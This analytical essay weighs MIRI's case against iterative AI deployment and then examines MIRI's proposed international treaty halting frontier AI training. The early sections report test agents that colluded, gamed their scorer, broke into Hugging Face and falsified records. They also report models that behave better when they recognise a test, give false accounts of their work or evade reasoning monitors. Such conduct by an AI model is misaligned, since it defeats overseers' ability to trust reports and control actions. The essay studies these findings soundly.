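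The most common reply to the "first critical try" argument is that there may be years when models are capable enough to reveal the hard problems but not capable enough to overpower humanity. In a debate about this on the LessWrong copy of *The problem*, one commenter agreed that slower progress would help research on controlling misaligned AI, but was more pessimistic about using those years for scientific breakthroughs and questioned whether even three years of work with near-human systems would change the conclusion. This is a considerably weaker claim than saying researchers would have no prior experience with the problem. The disagreement is then about how much researchers can do in three years, and people who study current models can produce evidence about that.

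Another reply is that a takeover would be slow. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that machines may surpass people at almost everything, but thinks that extinction scenarios ignore the work of moving materials around the world and preparing a coordinated attack without anyone noticing. If Kaveh is right, people would have time to respond even to a superintelligence, and could survive the first serious failure. This reply is weaker against the kind of takeover Christiano describes, which need not kill anyone. And if people had already put an AI in charge of factories and computing centres, it could get much of the physical work done with human help.

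*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reprints a complaint by Mechanize, a company with a commercial stake in AI development, that the book's case cannot be proved wrong. The complaint has some merit, since MIRI can explain both a well-behaved model, which might be biding its time, and a badly behaved one. But the individual parts of the argument yield testable predictions. For instance, if models behaved the same way whether or not they recognised a test, one of the main reasons for distrusting tests would be much weaker.

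Iterative deployment has a weakness in that smooth progress in capability can still produce an abrupt change in results. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points, and one rated 400 above about 91%. A player who improves steadily therefore goes from nearly always losing to nearly always winning, and the number of games in between depends on the speed of improvement. MIRI points out that in Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. So even if progress is continuous, as OpenAI believes, developers also need enough releases, and enough time between them, while failure is still survivable.

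Recursive self-improvement could shorten that time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Someone who thinks lessons from weak models do carry over could still reach that conclusion if they think developers will not have time to learn them.

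The two sides also combine probabilities in opposite ways. MIRI stresses that developers must solve many problems at the first attempt. If they had an independent 90% chance of solving each of ten problems, they would solve all ten only 35% of the time. OpenAI stresses defence in depth, in which an accident happens only if every layer of protection fails. Five independent layers that each fail 30% of the time would all fail together in about one case in 400. Both calculations are wrong if the failures are linked. A model that could deceive its overseers might get past all five layers at once, and if the chance of that were 10%, a sixth layer with the same weakness would not reduce it. But one insight into how models form goals might solve several of the ten problems together.

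### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment and had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to work from. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they report that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

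OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them apart. Some had tasks that were impossible by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues to how the scoring worked. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they went ahead because it would help the group.

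Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores so that the others could have the information. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small, successful falsifications. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not the staff.

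People who favour iteration can point out that this failure was survivable and taught developers a great deal. The agents acted early and in large numbers rather than waiting for a decisive moment, and they left an enormous record that outside investigators could read within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces a later model that the company considers its best aligned. OpenAI used the incident to design a new test of how well that model restrains itself, which is roughly how supporters describe iteration working.

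The dates are less encouraging, because the break-in went unnoticed for about a week while OpenAI was preparing to publish an account of how iterative deployment had helped it handle much smaller failures. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. It contained the activity and informed Hugging Face the next day. Also on 20 July, it published the account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff using a model built for long tasks had seen failures that the existing tests missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had strengthened the case for iterative deployment.

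Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and the first large waves of activity on the internet to June, before the July attack. They also stress that the public did not learn how serious that attack was until August. Iteration requires developers to find and fix each failure before a worse one follows, and on this account OpenAI did not manage that in the summer of 2026. This is evidence against the way a leading company practises iteration, but only indirect evidence against iteration itself, since faster detection and fewer simultaneous experiments might have stopped the sequence of failures. Amodei has cited the incident in arguing for a slowdown.

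The incident supports the first step of MIRI's argument better than the second. Training had produced agents that pursued a passing score in ways their developers plainly did not want. But nothing in the investigation suggests that the agents had a hidden long-term aim or behaved well until they could win. They misbehaved at the first opportunity, just to get a passing score. MIRI would say that early attempts should be clumsy, which is consistent with its argument, but an agent patiently hiding its aims would have acted quite differently.

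It is also unclear what developers learned from the Hugging Face incident. A test modelled on it can show whether a new model repeats the behaviour, but not why the old one behaved that way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. It would also help to retrain models without parts of that data and see what changes. A developer that doesn't know the cause may end up with a model that avoids the behaviour in that situation but in few others.

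### Can AI do the alignment research?

The last step in the case for iteration is using each model to help align the next. MIRI thinks this is unsound because it relies on systems that nobody has aligned to do unusually difficult work. The most direct test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026 by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, a group in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave AI agents ten common failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and inventing facts.

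Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

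share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that rose from 0.40 to 0.70 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method got zero overall if it showed no improvement on just one of them.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not been aiming at, in models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans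 20%.

The human comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of them partly lucky. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The winning methods may also have had side effects. For half of the failures, the winning method lowered the model's instruction-following score by about 10 to 12 percentage points, a drop too small for the study's own check to detect reliably.

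One part of the study tested whether a weaker AI could align a stronger one, which is closer to the situation that matters. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full process. This is good evidence that lessons from a weaker model can carry over to a slightly stronger one. But the two models were very close in general ability, at 156 and 158 on the study's index. The alignment score also came from an audit of behaviour, so a better score does not answer MIRI's objection that behaviour does not reveal goals.

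Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of it produced a winning result. They do not claim that these findings would hold for agents that tried harder to avoid detection. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they expect slower progress in studying serious failures that appear only over days of work. In that case alignment would still advance, but capabilities could advance faster because feedback there comes more quickly.

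An earlier Anthropic experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents working on one well-defined problem closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct answers, for about $18,000. AI is clearly good at alignment problems that come with a score, and the dispute is over whether it can also solve problems that lack one.

### Judging ideas that have no score

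*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can tell a good safety proposal from a bad one. Experienced safety researchers rated research proposals written by a Claude model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. From these ratings, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident that one was clearly better. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the better proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

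With 92 pairs, random guessing would give 50% with a standard deviation of about five points, so even the best model was only just distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored at about chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents' work. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that both people and models had too little information, since the researchers apparently spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers.

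Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53%. It rose to 68% when they had talked and felt strongly confident, and reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues kept the pairs with the widest difference in ratings. Experts therefore barely agree on which of two ordinary proposals is better. This gives some support to a seldom-discussed argument in *The problem*, where MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would solve alignment, because few people can recognise a solution that would not kill everyone. If experts cannot agree on good research, they will struggle to check research that AI produces, and agents that excel at raising scores will not remove the difficulty. However, TASTE measures only disagreement about which project is more promising, which is a milder problem than failing to notice that a finished solution is wrong.

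### Do models behave differently under test?

MIRI's claim about weak and strong systems is hard to test directly, since no model today has a real chance of taking over. Researchers can test the related question of whether models behave differently when they have reason to think someone is watching.

The clearest change so far appeared in November 2026, in peralice's small study *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The study used a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The study took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice describes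 it as tentative.

Both sides can use these numbers. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the warning, and its average of about 10% across the whole benchmark was a third of the next best model's, so something in its training had worked. But it was also the first model in these tests whose behavior depended strongly on being told about the test, so its low average may partly reflect better recognition of tests. At first peralice took some of the cheating flags for grading errors because the model's account of its work was convincing, but closer inspection showed that the account was false.

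Anthropic's audits show a similar trend. The company looks inside a model for signs that it regards a situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that such signs appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. At OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more awareness of being tested and was better in some cases at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), thinks developers are losing ground if scores stay level while tests become easier for models to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

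A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters so much for iteration. Suppose a developer begins with a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes every test. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of failing each test, 50 clean results would reduce the chance of danger to about half of one per cent. Now suppose also that two in five dangerous models can recognise every test and behave well throughout. After 50 clean results the chance of danger is still about 29%, and a thousand more would leave it there. In terms of *k*, each round of testing removes a lot of risk at first and then almost none. To reduce the risk further, developers need another kind of evidence, such as from examining the model's internal workings or from tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary use.

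### What would change each side's mind

The worst discovery for supporters of iteration would be a model that passed its tests, went into wide use, and then turned out to have been concealing an aim. They should also worry if developers fixed a failure in one model and found it again in the next, better hidden, because that would suggest the fixes were making failures harder to detect. Another bad sign would be a run of incidents in which detection took longer each time while the interval between models got shorter. The summer of 2026 looked a little like this at one company, but that is too little evidence to establish a trend.

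MIRI's case would weaken if repairs kept working across large jumps in capability, including after heavy training on other tasks. It would weaken more if one group of researchers hid goals in models and other groups could reliably find them without relying on the models' behaviour, and kept doing so as models grew stronger. MIRI could still answer, correctly, that none of those models had a real option to take over, and the same would be true in any experiment short of the handover. But the "first critical try" is frightening only because MIRI expects the AI to have the wrong goals and to hide them, and researchers can gather evidence on both points beforehand.

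Both cases depend partly on whether a model behaves the same way when it thinks it is being tested as when it thinks the situation is real. Tests would deserve more trust if the two behaviours stayed similar across successive models, and less each year if they diverged. Anthropic already looks for signs of test awareness inside its models, but cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changes their behaviour, or in which direction.

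## The international halt that MIRI proposes

MIRI wants alignment solved before anyone builds superintelligence because it believes developers will get no second try. It chose to pursue a treaty because it also judged that persuading governments was more promising than continuing alignment research.

### From alignment research to policy

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that it had since become less hopeful about a technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. MIRI also wrote that it had become more hopeful about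 politics, because the public and policymakers took arguments about extinction more seriously than it had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

MIRI still thought a halt was improbable. In the update, it called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and judged all other known plans even less likely to succeed. Small changes in these estimates could reverse that ranking. If someone gave policy a 4% chance of success and research 2%, lowering the first or raising the second by three points would put research ahead. One reader of the update objected that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of progress was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Someone defending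 the update replied that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't think alignment would take too long.

Lisa Thiergart, who was at MIRI, also disagreed. In a footnote to the update, Thiergart argued that research was still the institute's main strength and that it should hire more empirical researchers. Thiergart expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and from technical work on safety standards than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later, no government has adopted a halt, which fits that forecast, although lawmakers in two countries now want to ban superintelligence.

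MIRI's communications strategy, published in May 2024, aims to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, on the grounds that nothing less will prevent catastrophe. MIRI is pursuing this aim with a small budget. At the end of 2024, it had about $16 million in reserve and expected to spend $6.5 to $7 million in 2025.

### When the halt would end

The strategy update sets two conditions for lifting a halt. People must understand AI drastically better than they do now, and they must be able to keep powerful systems away from malicious or careless users. MIRI acknowledges that regulators may have trouble telling when it is safe to resume development.

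To get round this difficulty, Soares has suggested that researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and work instead on making people more intelligent, or on whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The smarter people would then work out alignment. MIRI thinks this route is far less risky and that regulators could judge its success more easily. Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability, though some of their colleagues are more hopeful.

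Putting enhancement first could make the halt very long. If it worked only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would not start work for about 25 years. Emulation might be quicker, but it needs detailed maps of the brain's wiring. A draft treaty by MIRI staff would allow restrictions on this field, called connectomics, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Whoever ran the treaty would have to decide whether to permit research that Soares regards as a way out.

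MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests more concrete conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop the technology. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments could end it early.

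### The off switch and three alternatives

MIRI's fallback, the off switch, would help only if governments recognised the danger in time to use it. Scher and colleagues doubt that they would, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control not only training but also who runs the model and for what.

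In a research agenda, the same MIRI team compares a halt with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In a US National Project, the American government races to build the most advanced systems and then controls AI development everywhere. Under Light-Touch, which is close to the present situation, private companies develop AI with little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another's progress by threatening to damage rival projects. The team rated all four scenarios on four dangers, including "bad lock-in", in which harmful political arrangements become permanent.

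| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's own judgements and apply to a halt that is already working. The agenda lists the difficulty of getting one as a separate drawback. Choosing between policies would require combining the top row with the chance that the halt holds, as in the break-even calculation. The agenda also has no scenario for slower development under binding safety tests, which is roughly what Amodei now proposes.

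### Limits on training

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Its limits on training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses, usually called FLOP. Anyone could train with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft prohibits larger runs, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

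This limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the permitted maximum. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error and for better training methods.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training of them to 10^23 operations.

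Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft exempts small groups of chips. The largest cluster an owner could keep unregistered has the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. The time needed to reach the prohibited size is then

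10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues make a more pessimistic assumption, that the owner uses a less precise number format and gets 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second from each chip. On that assumption the run takes two years. Either way, few people would find it practical.

The limit on further training of existing models is easier to break. The same 16 chips would reach 10^23 operations in six months under the first assumption and in ten weeks under the second. A small group that wanted to make a downloaded model more dangerous could therefore exceed the limit with hardware it did not have to register.

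### Finding the chips, and hidden projects

Every larger cluster would have to be in a registered facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, often without moving them. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Such tracking is feasible because the industry is concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features.

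The hardest task would be to find clusters that someone had hidden. The table uses the team's faster assumption about chip speed.

| Chips in the cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target date for registration | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
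| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The team set the target dates so that inspectors would reach most clusters shortly before those clusters could complete a prohibited run. But the last row conflicts with the draft, which requires countries to register every cluster above the 16-chip threshold within 120 days. The team evidently expects many small clusters to miss that deadline.

An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs the power supply of a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. For smaller sites, investigators would rely on sales records, interviews and informers. The draft would protect informers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Smuggling has already made the search harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have reached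 China illegally.

A hidden project could exceed the limit, but not by much. A run a thousand times larger than the limit would take 32 years with 1,000 chips and a little over three years with 10,000. If only runs that large were dangerous, inspectors would have a good chance of finding the site before the run finished. The agreement is much less secure if a few times 10^24 operations are enough to train a dangerous system.

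Registering a chip does not show how its owner uses it. Inspectors could compare a facility's power use with the work it declares, rerun some of that work, or require slow connections between chips, which are enough for running most models but not for training large ones. Reliable monitoring devices inside the chips would take an estimated two to five years to develop.

The draft also allows surprise inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country. But each inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. As a safeguard, each would run its own intelligence operation and could treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

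### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Limits on computation become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that would take the 16-chip cluster five years to train today would take about ten weeks in three years' time and about a week in five years' time. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the registration threshold from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years. Some advances are also sudden, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, which alone gave about two years' worth of progress.

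For this reason the draft also restricts research into better ways to train general AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. A technical body would decide which projects to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

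Checking compliance means monitoring people as well as computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The team cites as a precedent a programme that found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War. But a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and the team acknowledges that this would be hard to detect.

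A long halt would require the research ban to be almost perfect. Even if the ban slowed progress so much that the computation needed for a given result fell by only a sixth each year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 1,500 over 40 years. The 16-chip cluster could then do in about 30 hours what now takes it five years. The technical body could lower the limits as this happened, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The length of a halt therefore affects its chance of holding, although the earlier worked cases treated the two as independent. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 77% chance of lasting five years and a 13% chance of lasting 40.

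AI has also changed since the team wrote the draft. The team judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, AI agents at Anthropic were devising and testing training methods by themselves. The draft leaves existing models in use, so its ban on research would now have to cover research those models do inside registered data centres. Enforcing that would mean monitoring what the models are asked to do, which the team expected to be much harder than detecting a training run.

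### Enforcement by force

Members would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed or there were no time for them, any member could, under the draft, take "Protective Actions" against a country or group that was developing superintelligence or about to. These could include seizing chips, bombing data centres and sabotage by hacking. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

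The team cites cases such as the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear programme to show that states do act in this way, not that it works. North Korea left the treaty that forbade it nuclear weapons, then built them despite sanctions.

Opponents of a halt often fear that it could start the kind of war it is meant to prevent. The draft gives them some reason to, because it presumes that any unauthorised work above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. That presumption would cover a company that trained a mediocre language model with twice the permitted computation. The response must be proportionate, but the member that attacks first decides for itself what is proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews that decision only afterwards. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each probably block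 a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues answer that countries would defend themselves against superintelligence whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that clear rules make miscalculation less likely. This is a reasonable argument for writing the rules down. But the threat of force is most believable against small countries without nuclear weapons. The two countries with the most chips can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the agreement between them depends mainly on both governments believing that superintelligence would kill their own people too.

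### A surge when the halt ends

Critics of pauses also worry about what happens when a pause breaks down. The draft leaves existing chips in place and lets factories make more, so that people can keep using today's AI. If the world's stock of chips doubled every two years during a ten-year halt, developers would restart with 32 times as many. If a country with one data centre of 100,000 H100s abandoned the agreement, it could finish a training run a thousand times larger than the limit in about four months.

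Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen that interval to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but the world would lose the benefits of the AI it already has. They chose the milder version and gave the Executive Council power to cap chip production. The research ban would also reduce any surge, because developers would have fewer unused ideas to try. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters. To reassure members who doubt that others would comply, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's data centres that can permanently shut the centres down.

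These measures work best if a country leaves openly and follows the procedure. If the agreement collapsed suddenly after several years of growth in chip production, the world could be in more danger than if no halt had been tried.

### Surveillance and political power

The draft would have governments track researchers, inspect private data centres and examine training data. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, and they suggest narrow legal authority, international oversight and openness as safeguards. They mainly reply that the present course is far worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

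That reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Readers who think it is decades away would see the halt as bringing surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. MIRI's own ratings are also less favourable to the halt than the reply suggests, since the halt and Light-Touch both receive "medium" for bad lock-in. However, MIRI does not expect Light-Touch to last, and it rates the US National Project, which could follow it, as "high".

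The coalition's decision-making process poses a further difficulty. The agreement has no expiry date, and the Executive Council can amend it for every member without a general vote. Unless the Council admitted other governments, two would write the rules on AI research for the whole world. Because both would have to agree, it would be harder to weaken the limits in a hurry, but also harder to end a halt that one of them had come to find useful.

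### Why China might agree, or refuse

A halt that left out China would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

The draft offers China equal status with the United States, a veto, and inspectors inside American data centres. It might also give China access to more chips, since sales between members would normally be approved, whereas American export controls now restrict what Chinese companies can buy. China would gain from halting a race in which it is behind, and the team lists the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks.

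Other terms would suit China less. The ban on research into chip manufacturing would stop China from catching up in the field where it is weakest, and China could buy manufacturing equipment only with American consent. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would also need an arrangement that Beijing could accept. The team's model is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it observes the terms and lets inspectors verify its compliance.

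China's government has not publicly accepted the premise that would make such a bargain attractive. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised "fearmongering", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). At the time, President Trump also played down the warnings and stressed the American lead.

### Banning superintelligence is narrower than halting AI

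Some campaigners want to ban only superintelligence. The main advocate of this policy is ControlAI, a British nonprofit. Its founder, Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that other AI development should continue because it is vital for defence, science and the economy. Miotti rejects a global regulator and proposes instead that a coalition of strong countries ban superintelligence at home, use its control over the chip supply to verify agreements, and deter everyone else from building it.

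MIRI wants to stop AI development long before superintelligence because nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous. A law that banned only superintelligence would be useless if the authorities could identify one only after it existed. The ban therefore has to cover some of the steps that lead to superintelligence, and the more steps it covers, the closer it comes to a halt.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK Parliament, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, police, intelligence services or government. The bill would make it an offence to set out to improve an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology on its own. It would also ban automated AI research unless people approve its aims and methods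 at each stage. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Frontier companies already train models to be better at computer security and use them in research, so the bill could stop much of their current work.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, including AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks and any model that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition may come close to describing models already on sale. MIRI, by contrast, wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and it does not think a regulator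 could write adequate safety rules today.

| | What it would ban | What could continue | Where it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations and research that advances general AI | Existing models, smaller runs, specialised AI | Worldwide, with force as a last resort |
| ControlAI | AI that could defeat the state's authorities, and specified steps towards it | Other AI, with precautions set by ministers | The UK, with a duty to seek an international agreement |
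| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks, or could disempower humanity | Other advanced AI, once the new agency has set rules | The US, with a policy of seeking international agreements |

### How far governments had moved by December 2026

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The British government declined to support it the same day, but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbench bills rarely become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon,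 While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill's next debate is set for 13 November and it is unlikely to get much further.

The government had also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. Sobel had proposed one in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. This rejection matters more for MIRI's strategy than the bill's fate, because a domestic emergency power is close to the least demanding form of off switch. MIRI expects the off switch to win over people who reject a ban, but this government rejected both.

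Sanders and Casar announced their proposal on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would limit infrastructure rather than the technology itself. The September announcement describes the bill as forthcoming and calls for prison sentences of up to 20 years.

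Diplomacy between the United States and China has produced talks but no limits on training. Axios reported in September that, after a summit that month, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that neither side's written statements mentioned this agreement.

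Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their treaty. In the first two stages, the United States and China make joint declarations, open secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They begin negotiating binding limits in the third stage, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. The incident channel and the November statements belong to the first two stages, but neither country has publicly agreed to notify the other of training runs. A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions would not prevent either country from training a more capable model.

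## Responsible scaling policies: conditions for going on

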